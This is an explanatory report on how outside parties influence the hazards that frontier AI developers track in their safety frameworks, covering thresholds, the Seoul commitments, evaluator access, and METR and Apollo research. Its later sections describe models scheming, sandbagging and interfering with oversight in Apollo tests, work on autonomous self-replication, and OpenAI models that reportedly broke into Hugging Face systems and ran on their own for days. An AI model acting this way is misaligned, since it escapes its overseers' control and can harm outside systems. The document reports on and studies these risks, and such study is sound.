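# Outside influence on which hazards frontier AI developers track

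## What does it mean for a developer to track a hazard?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since September 2023, a growing number of them have published safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a developer names a few severe hazards, such as biological weapons and cyberattack, states how capable a model would have to be before each becomes a serious concern, and commits to protective measures once a model reaches that level. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most appeared after the AI Seoul Summit of May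 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish one.

The lists of hazards are short. METR found that biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research were the most common entries. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, lists only biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, while Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation (using a model to change beliefs or behavior by deceptive or exploitative means) and NVIDIA includes unlawful discrimination at scale. Whether a hazard is listed can determine whether a company tests for it before a release, and sometimes whether the release goes ahead. Industry bodies, governments, outside testers, scientists and campaigners therefore have reason to care what the lists contain.

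Frameworks began as voluntary documents. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write one, publish it and comply with it. Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to set measurable tiers for each "systemic risk", the EU's term for a large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. OpenAI covers these legal duties in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For legal purposes, OpenAI uses a lower threshold that also includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

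### From a hazard to a safeguard

A developer tracks a hazard when it has set a threshold for that hazard and promised to test for it. Tracking requires five connected parts: the named hazard, a threat model, a capability threshold, a test and a safeguard. The entry for biological and chemical weapons in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has all five.

A threat model describes who or what causes the harm, by what steps, and what the AI model contributes. In this case, the worry is that a terrorist with only a basic technical background makes a known biological or chemical agent with the model's help. OpenAI derives its capability threshold from this threat model. A model reaches "High" when it gives such a novice meaningful help beyond what unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 would have given. Specialists call this extra help uplift. The next level, "Critical", applies when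 a model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or when the model, connected to laboratory equipment, can carry out the whole process with no human involved.

OpenAI runs automated tests before release to find out whether a model has reached High or Critical. Domain experts wrote the biological tests, which cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Some questions are about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. OpenAI can follow up with slower studies, such as laboratory trials or assessments by outside evaluators. If the model is at High, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before release and must protect the model from theft. If it is at Critical, OpenAI commits to halt further development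 until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) describes the same logic as an "if-then" commitment in its announcement of the third version of its own policy.

These commitments can delay a developer's work and limit who can use its models. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that many Astra training and evaluation jobs would stay paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September, the company's first at that level. In November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave the same rating to a model for finding security flaws and released it only to vetted customers.

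Testing is the weak part of tracking a hazard. After two and a half years with its policy, Anthropic reported that its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but that it could not tell whether they had passed them. The models did well on most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, though good scores did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models arrive before such studies finish. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. When it is this unclear whether a model has passed a threshold, whoever words the threshold or designs the test may have as much effect as whoever got the hazard onto the list.

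### Three degrees of attention

Developers also deal with many hazards that have no threshold. OpenAI's framework is unusually clear about the different levels of attention hazards get. Its Tracked Categories, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, get the closest attention. Each has formal thresholds and tests for each covered release.

At the next level down, a company studies a hazard without binding itself to a threshold. OpenAI calls these hazards Research Categories and has five of them, including nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown. It has committed to developing threat models and tests for them, and to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible.

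The lowest degree of tracking is ordinary product safety, which consists of usage rules, refusals and abuse investigations. OpenAI has handled persuasion this way since 2025. It prohibits the use of its products for political campaigning and looks for influence operations, but its Preparedness Framework sets no level of persuasive ability that would delay a release.

A hazard's appearance in a developer's framework is weak evidence that the developer tracks it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattack, weapons and loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system). It sets risk tiers for the other three but not for manipulation, which it calls an exploratory area.

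A dispute from 2026 shows how the difference can matter in practice. OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, when the company runs a model rated High in cybersecurity on a large scale internally. The framework describes the risk as cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, which is only a Research Category. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) recounts that safety experts said in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High in cybersecurity, without the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when both abilities were present, and that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. Because there was no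 formal threshold for autonomy, the two sides had no agreed measure to settle the dispute. In July, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reportedly worked on their own for days, which Fortune said would seem to meet the standard.

### Where outsiders can act, and who decides

An outsider can try to influence a framework at four points: naming a hazard, getting it admitted, specifying it, and testing for it.

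Anyone can publish a warning about a hazard, but each developer decides whether to examine it. In the first version of its framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI promised a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, the "unknown unknowns". It dropped that language from the second version. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI now revises its list only once a risk has become known, whereas the older approach allowed for risks that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI does say it takes in feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government.

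Getting a hazard onto the tracked list is harder. OpenAI applies five criteria: there must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, "net new" (not already possible with tools from before frontier AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Outsiders have no vote, and for the legal document, OpenAI lists who may propose an update, all of whom work inside the company's governance, from the head of preparedness to the general counsel. Lawmakers, however, can require a company to address a hazard whatever the company's criteria are.

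Specifying a hazard means writing its threat model and threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, with information from outside experts. Anthropic reworded its February 2026 threshold for automated AI research because outside readers found it unclear, according to the version history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). "Doubling the rate of progress" could have referred to the capabilities of AI systems or to the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities.

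Outsiders get closest to the models during testing, on terms that the developer sets. OpenAI works with third parties when it judges that a release needs deeper testing and when such testing is "available and feasible". In November 2026 it signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. The evaluators report their findings, but the Safety Advisory Group recommends how to respond to test results, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Anthropic has moved some control over outside review away from its management. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, has had the power to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

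### Four possible outcomes

If outside input changes a framework, the change can take four forms.

Widening adds a hazard that no existing category covered. Its sign is a new entry with a threshold of its own.

Refining a category keeps its heading but makes the text under it more precise. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic split its threshold for automated AI research in two and added a threshold for help to state weapons programs. Such changes are frequent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than three years after the first version.

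Harmonizing makes different companies' categories, definitions or measures more alike. Convergence in wording or method is a sign of it, and the evidence is stronger when a company acknowledges borrowing from another. OpenAI states in footnotes to its 2025 framework that it drew partly on Meta's framework for its five criteria and that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's.

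Narrowing removes a hazard or moves it to a lower level of attention. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, lists OpenAI's original categories as cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. By April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework and made nuclear and radiological weapons a Research Category. The same revision split up model autonomy, both refining and narrowing that category. It kept the thresholds for self-improvement, which it defined more sharply, and dropped those for long-range autonomy and self-replication.

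Suppose a panel of water engineers proposes that developers track "AI-assisted sabotage of water supplies". If the panel means a hacker taking over the controls of a treatment plant, the cyber category already covers it, since METR's description of that category includes attacks on critical infrastructure. A developer might still add the plant to its threat model and build a simulated control system for its tests. That would be refining, and someone who only counted category headings would miss the change.

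Now suppose the panel is worried that a model could coach people to physically sabotage pumps and valves. Neither the cyber category nor the weapons category clearly fits. If a developer gave this hazard its own threshold and test, the list of tracked hazards would grow. But the proposal would first have to meet criteria like OpenAI's, and it might well fail, because saboteurs could damage pumps before AI existed and a utility can often limit the harm by shutting off supply and warning residents. If it failed, the developer could still study the problem without setting a threshold, or forbid such requests in its usage rules. The engineers would then have had some effect, but the list would not have changed.

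### The channels

Outside input arrives by seven main routes, and they differ in what they have to offer.

| Channel | What it supplies | Where it can most easily act |
|---|---|---|
| Industry body (the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that AI companies support) | Shared definitions, guidance on thresholds, common testing practice | Specifying |
| Governments | Legal duties, classified knowledge, tests by state institutes | Admitting, specifying, testing |
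| Evaluators | Independent tests of models and safeguards | Testing |
| Domain experts | Knowledge of which steps are hard for an attacker | Specifying, testing |
| International report (the *International AI Safety Report*) | A scientific synthesis of evidence on many hazards | Naming |
| EU drafting (the Code of Practice) | A list of risks that signatories must assess | Naming, admitting |
| Civil society | Proposals for missing hazards, public criticism | Naming |

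Some of these inputs are hard to replace. For example, OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so it depends on US national security officials for that part of its work.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Much of the advice is private. OpenAI names the kinds of bodies it listens to, but apart from the footnotes on Meta and Anthropic, its framework does not link specific advice to specific changes. Contracts can also restrict what evaluators disclose. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. Under them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, tell readers how such limits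 affect its conclusions.

The channels also overlap. A biologist may advise a developer one year and a government institute the next, and carry the same idea to both. METR proposed the kind of policy that became the safety framework, compares the resulting frameworks, and now tests models inside OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* draws heavily on the expertise of the Forum's member companies, so when a member's framework resembles the Forum's guidance, the idea may have started with the member.

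Adopting a policy first also doesn't show that a company influenced the others. Anthropic claims that its 2023 policy encouraged other companies to adopt similar ones, and points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. Anthropic may be right, but METR had introduced the concept earlier in 2023, and OpenAI credits METR's proposal, together with industry practice, in its legal document. All three companies could have been responding to the same idea and the same political pressure. OpenAI's footnote is much better evidence for the narrower claim that Anthropic influenced OpenAI's reports on capabilities and safeguards.

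An acknowledgment of that kind, or a legal duty that a company says it is meeting, is about the strongest public evidence available. The next strongest is distinctive wording that appears in a dated submission and then in a later framework. Even acknowledgments call for some caution, because a company benefits from looking consultative and may leave out advisers whose role it would rather not discuss. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework and intended to involve external organizations as its approach developed. It did not name them or say what they would be able to change.

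## What did companies promise about outside input, and what do their frameworks say?

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments presented the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement with sixteen companies. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The agreement also covers whom a company should consult when it writes its framework. OpenAI signed it more than two years before announcing that it would involve external organizations in its next framework.

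### The company commitments

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the first sixteen signatories. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Days before the Paris summit, the government added more names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the total to twenty.

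AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces all eight numbered paragraphs of the agreement in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the second paragraph, each company is to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. These thresholds "should be defined with input from trusted actors", including the company's home government "as appropriate". The company should also explain how it decided on them and give examples of situations it would find intolerable.

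The obligation is loose. The text doesn't define "trusted actor", so each company can choose its own. "As appropriate" lets a company decide whether to ask its home government, that of the country where it has its headquarters, at all.

The clause also applies only to thresholds. The signatories promised frameworks "focused on severe risks", but the agreement doesn't specify who decides which risks those are. Under the clause, a company that tracks biological weapons but not manipulation should ask outsiders how much help with a weapon would be too much, but it has no duty to ask them whether it should track manipulation too. An adviser could raise the subject anyway, but the company has not promised to respond.

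Two other passages relate more directly to the choice of hazards. The companies agreed to take account of best practice, international standards and science on "AI risk identification". They also agreed to carry out internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". Red-teaming means having people probe a model for dangerous behavior, as an attacker might. This search could find a hazard that is not on anyone's list, but the agreement does not require a company to add what its red team finds.

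In the last paragraph, companies separately agreed to explain "how, if at all," governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and their compliance with those frameworks. This commitment is wider than the clause on thresholds, since a framework that omits an important hazard is arguably inadequate. But it only requires an explanation, so a company could meet it by stating that it had consulted nobody.

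The signatories did not all have the same hazards in mind. In the government's announcement, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, welcomed the industry's growing attention to misinformation, data security and bias, which he called some of the most pressing concerns. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, welcomed "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous to the public. The agreement allowed for both views because it let each company decide which hazards to list.

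### The ministers' plan for shared thresholds

A day later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which does name hazards. One is a model that meaningfully helps people outside government develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that evades human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. The statement's list of severe risks does not include cyberattack, which most developers track.

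OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, already had categories for weapons and for model autonomy, so the statement cannot be the reason OpenAI tracks these hazards. It did give political backing to hazards that some leading developers were already tracking, which might have encouraged other companies to include them.

The ministers also wanted common thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented their statement as the first agreement among countries to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. The statement itself is more cautious. In it, the ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds and to define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. Their "ambition" was to develop proposals for consideration before the Paris summit. They set no threshold in Seoul and assigned no particular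 body to draft one. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, although one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed the company commitments the day before.

On paper, this plan gave outsiders a larger role than the companies had offered. It gave civil society a part in deciding both which capabilities count as dangerous and where to set the thresholds.

The frameworks that companies later published show little sign that they agreed risk thresholds with governments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) checked twelve frameworks for any process of consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators on how much risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind scored 10% on this point and the other eleven companies scored zero. Companies may have spoken with officials privately, and some have separate agreements under which government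 institutes test their models before release.

### Whom the frameworks name

Some signatories had no framework in which to describe outside input. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty had published one by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The six include all three Chinese signatories.

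The existing frameworks mention many kinds of outsider. Anthropic's entry below is based on its July 2026 policy. The others are based on the versions that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025, which the companies may have changed since.

| Company | Outside parties | What they are asked about or told | What becomes of their advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside experts, independent reviewers, a compliance reviewer | Whether its risk reports are sound; whether it followed its own procedures | Not binding; reviewers publish their comments when the policy requires a full review |
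| OpenAI | Academics, independent experts, industry bodies, the US government, outside testers and security auditors | Emerging risks; capabilities; whether safeguards work | Not binding; OpenAI's leadership decides and its board can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Outside experts, "appropriate government authorities" | Experts: protective measures. Authorities: models that pose a material risk to public safety | Optional and advisory |
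| Meta | Outside experts, "where relevant" | Risk management | No formal power to challenge a decision |
| Microsoft | The Frontier Model Forum, outside reviewers in general terms | Forum: details of safeguards | No concrete commitment to an outside audit |
| Amazon | Other developers, government agencies, the Frontier Model Forum | Patterns of attack and responses to them | An exchange of information, with no power over Amazon's decisions |
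| xAI | Vetted outside red teams, government agencies | Unredacted versions of its publications | xAI "may" share these; no commitment to outside tests of safeguards |
| G42 | Outside experts, outside auditors, the government of the United Arab Emirates | Experts: capabilities and safeguards. Auditors: compliance, every year. Government: detailed information | G42 seeks expert advice "as deemed appropriate" |

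Most entries are types of adviser, such as "experts", rather than specific organizations that a reader could ask about their recommendations. In several cases, the outside party only receives information. Where companies do ask for advice, it is mostly about how capable a model is or whether safeguards work, which are questions that come up after a company has chosen which hazards to track.

Meta comes closest to giving outsiders a way to add a hazard. Its framework describes periodic workshops and threat-modeling exercises with experts, and allows for these to identify "entirely new risk domains." Meta says it would then design tests for the new threat. Stelling and colleagues gave this provision one of the highest marks for dealing with new risks, but they noted two weaknesses: Meta does not say how often it holds the exercises, and it adds a risk only if a model can carry out a threat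 scenario from start to finish, so it could overlook a model that helps with just part of one.

Companies can also withdraw these provisions. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, xAI had dropped this commitment and said in the new version only that it "may" give vetted red teams or government agencies fuller versions of what it publishes.

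Anthropic, by contrast, now lets external reviewers publish what they like under its current policy, including criticism of how it handled the review, as long as they protect confidential information. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, including Anthropic's May 2025 version, contained a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company says they should not depend on work from it and similar firms to survive.

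The policy requires a full, public review only when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. A review that the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests may be private and may cover only part of a report. The chief executive and another senior officer approve the report before Anthropic sends it to the board and the trust. Reviewers are sent the report within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Their comments will often come too late to affect the decision in question, though they may affect the next report or embarrass the company. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished earlier and calls the arrangement an experiment.

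These reviews could still influence which hazards are on the list. Anthropic must explain in each risk report how it chose the catastrophic risks it assessed, and reviewers comment on the quality of its reasoning. In its first risk report, Anthropic said it had concentrated on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". A reviewer who thought the number too small could say so in public. But the policy does not require anyone to answer whether the number is too small, and any change to the policy must still come from the chief executive and the officer responsible for it, with the board's approval.

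### What the scores measure

In a study at SaferAI, an organization that rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure in detail what the frameworks promise. They scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving 780 scores. A firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the results for consistency.

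The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas, one of which is risk identification. The median company scored 16% in that area. OpenAI scored highest with 32%, followed by Anthropic with 26%, while Cohere, Microsoft and Naver tied for last with 7%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. For risk identification, the ceiling was 47%, nearly three times the median but still less than half of the full score.

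Unknown risks account for 18 of the 53 points the imaginary company is still missing. They make up a fifth of the identification score, and no company scored above 10% on them.

One of the two criteria on unknown risks covers open-ended red-teaming by third parties, which means searching a model for dangers that nobody has specified in advance. To do well, a company has to commit to having outsiders do this before a model's release, and say how much time, access and expertise they will have and why that is enough. An ordinary red team might be told to get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. An open-ended team would look for any harm the model could do, and might discover a new type of hazard or a new route to a familiar one. Amazon scored 10% for hinting that red-teaming could reveal new risks. The other eleven companies scored zero, even though all twelve had endorsed external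 red-teaming for "novel threats" when they signed the Seoul commitments.

The companies may do more of this than they have promised. Anthropic published research on open-ended red-teaming in 2022, and the researchers cite OpenAI's GPT-4o report as a basis for structured exploration of hazards. The researchers gave no credit for either, because a company can stop doing something it has not written into its framework.

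Another criterion covers hazards that a company leaves out of its framework, and it is the study's most direct test of whether the company can defend those omissions. The researchers expected a framework to cover cyberattack, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and loss of control through automated AI research. A company that omits one can still score well if it gives a strong reason based on scientific literature, its own published threat modeling, or the views of named outside experts. It earns extra credit for saying what would make it start tracking the hazard. OpenAI scored 50%, Anthropic and G42 scored 25%, and no other company scored above 10%.

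Even OpenAI, which scored highest, does not explain which of its five public criteria for tracking a hazard each excluded hazard fails to meet. An outsider who wants to argue for adding a hazard has to guess at the objection. Cohere scored only 10%, but it explains that it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them immature, with unclear threat models and undeveloped testing methods. Critics therefore know what kind of evidence might change its mind.

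The frameworks score somewhat higher on the threat model criterion, which gives companies credit for having independent experts review their threat models. Anthropic, G42 and xAI scored 50%, and four others scored above zero. So seven of the twelve frameworks give outsiders some role in working out how a known hazard could cause harm, while only one hints at using them to look for unknown hazards. If companies follow their frameworks, outside input is much more likely to refine an existing category than to add a new one.

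The percentages have limits. The researchers stress that they scored published commitments, not practice. A careful company can therefore score below a careless one if its document is less detailed. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the usual safety documentation after promising to share test results. They did not judge the quality of the promised processes, and they describe their standard as aspirational. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. The study discloses this, but it is a reason for caution about G42's rank.

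The scores also do not distinguish tracking a hazard from mentioning it. The study credits OpenAI with "tracked subcategories" for long-range autonomy and self-replication, but OpenAI's framework lists these as Research Categories, which have no thresholds. The two criteria that deal specifically with third parties, on open-ended red-teaming and on reviewing threat models, carry only 14% of the weight in risk identification, so a company could in principle score 86% in that area without consulting anyone outside.

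### The case for discretion

One argument for promising so little is that a precise promise may commit a company to doing the wrong thing. Anthropic says that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. The Seoul commitments allowed for this by letting companies change their approach as the science developed, if they publicly explained why.

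After a year with its first policy, Anthropic reported several breaches of it. The company had finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline because staff wanted more time to get the best performance out of the model. It had also replaced some placeholder tests with better ones, although on one reading the policy required a formal amendment first. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules. It extended the interval between tests to six months.

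The other argument is about competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops to meet a strict standard and its competitors do not, the least careful companies will set the pace. In February 2026 it therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The Frontier Model Forum has also warned that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors use weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may be sensible while the science is unsettled, but object that outsiders cannot tell whether a company that changes a vague commitment has learned something or lowered its standards. They also point out that if each company measures its risks against those of its competitors, one company's lower standard can become the others' reason for lowering theirs.

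Both of the companies' arguments are about thresholds, tests and safeguards, and are much less convincing as reasons not to promise consultation. A company can commit to asking independent experts once a year whether its list of hazards is complete, and to publishing their answers, without knowing which biology test will work in 2028. This commitment wouldn't give a competitor much of an advantage either. The remaining objections are the cost, the risk of revealing sensitive information about weapons, and the embarrassment of having to turn down advice in public.

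Anthropic argues in its policy that outside bodies should eventually decide which companies must make a case for the safety of their models, and whether that case is good enough. Until such bodies exist, it says, auditors and standards organizations could do some of this work by voluntary agreement. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If Anthropic's case depends heavily on comparing its own risks with those of its competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

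## How did autonomy, automated AI research and scheming become tracked hazards?

Biological weapons and cyberattacks need a person who wants to do harm, but with autonomy, automated AI research and scheming, the danger may come from the model itself or from the company that builds it. An autonomous model could run copies of itself that nobody controls. Models that do AI research could speed up development until people can no longer check the results. A scheming model would covertly pursue aims that its developers did not intend. The outside organizations METR and Apollo Research built some of the best-known tests for these hazards, and METR's team was working before any company had a framework. If evaluators have put any hazard on a developer's list, it was most likely one of these three.

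### Autonomy

METR began as ARC Evals, the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano. In early 2023, the team tested whether versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could acquire money and computing power, copy themselves and keep running without help. METR dates its public update on that work to 17 March. In the safety document that accompanied GPT-4, OpenAI reported the team's preliminary finding that the model was ineffective at these tasks. The finding offered limited reassurance because ARC Evals had tested early versions that had not been specially trained for them.

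That August, a fuller study by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, named this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". They defined it as the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges. They built four agents by connecting GPT-4 and Claude to software that carried out each step the model proposed on a computer and showed it the result before it proposed the next. The agents attempted twelve tasks, from finding information in a file to setting up a language model on a new server, and completed only the easiest. The researchers warned that their tests could not rule out success by agents in the near future. They also argued that once a model has this ability, it may become much harder to limit what else it can do.

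The same team proposed the safety framework itself. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, dated 26 September 2023, ARC Evals asked that each policy leave room for third-party criticism.

Anthropic had published its first policy a week earlier, on 19 September, but ARC Evals had already been consulting with several parties on the idea. When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals with originating the approach and thanked the team for its expertise on tests of autonomy.

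The first frameworks adopted both the hazard and the format. Anthropic's framework required stronger safeguards for a model with low-level autonomous capabilities, which it would identify by a 50% success rate on a set of tasks. OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, reserved the highest level of its autonomy category for a model that could cover its own costs and replicate with very little human instruction. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, described a model that gathers resources and uses them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Both descriptions closely resemble the definition that Kinniment and colleagues had published. Magic, which builds coding models, adopted their exact term, according to METR.

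The three leading developers each kept replication as a tracked hazard for only nine to sixteen months. In October 2024 Anthropic turned general autonomy into a checkpoint, which leads to more testing but does not by itself require stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind left its autonomy level out of its February 2025 framework. OpenAI made replication a Research Category in April 2025, but still used METR's term, "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", as the heading.

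### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is a concern because it could speed up AI progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which AI agents take over AI research and many years of progress happen within months. Governments and safety researchers would then have much less time to respond than they had expected.

In the same study, METR wrote that developers had identified automated AI research as a key capability to monitor, and it does not claim to have put this hazard on their lists. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned in February 2023 that an AI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly. OpenAI's first framework placed AI research under model autonomy, and Google DeepMind's first framework gave it a separate entry.

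METR published RE-Bench, its main test of automated AI research, in November 2024, after all of these documents. Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues opened their paper on it by noting that safety policies already treated automated AI research as a capability to anticipate. They said no realistic test yet compared AI agents directly with people, and they wanted to supply one.

RE-Bench gives AI agents and human experts the same seven problems in research engineering, the practical work of building AI experiments and making them run well. One problem is to speed up code that runs on a graphics chip. Another is to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a much larger model. Everyone starts with a working but poor solution, which scores zero, and a strong solution prepared in advance scores one. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. The experts scored above zero in 82%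 of the attempts and matched or beat the strong solution in 24%.

The human experts gained more from extra time than the AI agents did. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Either side could divide the time into several attempts and count only the best one. The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as people. On the chip problem, one agent wrote faster code than any of the experts.

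These numbers are for 2024 models, and today's models are far more capable. RE-Bench also covers only part of research. Its problems have clear scores and quick feedback, and nobody has to decide which question is worth studying. A high score could therefore overstate how much of a real project an agent could take over.

Developers welcomed outside tests of this kind. In an answer published in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI reports that METR tested its o1 model on autonomy and AI research tasks. OpenAI was already tracking the risk that METR checked. OpenAI says that work with outside testers adds "an additional layer of validation for key risks".

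Since then METR has also begun to study how much AI is speeding up research inside a company, which is closer to the hazard itself. To help judge the risk from automated research, Anthropic has surveyed people about their use of its models. In May, METR (2026) reviewed that part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the wording and coarseness of its questions. Its own earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

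METR based its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, on much more private information. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers have little chance of settling that question themselves. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers on both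 sides were very unsure how to put it together.

METR may also have been one of the outside readers who prompted Anthropic to reword its threshold in April 2026. METR published its review of Anthropic's evidence a few weeks later, but the dates alone do not prove a connection.

### Scheming

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. For its best-known evidence, from December 2024, the organization gave models a goal and placed them in simulated situations where scheming would help them achieve it. Its researchers looked for covert behavior, such as misleading people, deliberately doing badly on a test or interfering with oversight. Five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, schemed in at least one of the six tests.

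Apollo showed that the models could scheme when a situation encouraged it. Its tests did not measure how often models scheme in ordinary use, and the models' goals came from the researchers' instructions.

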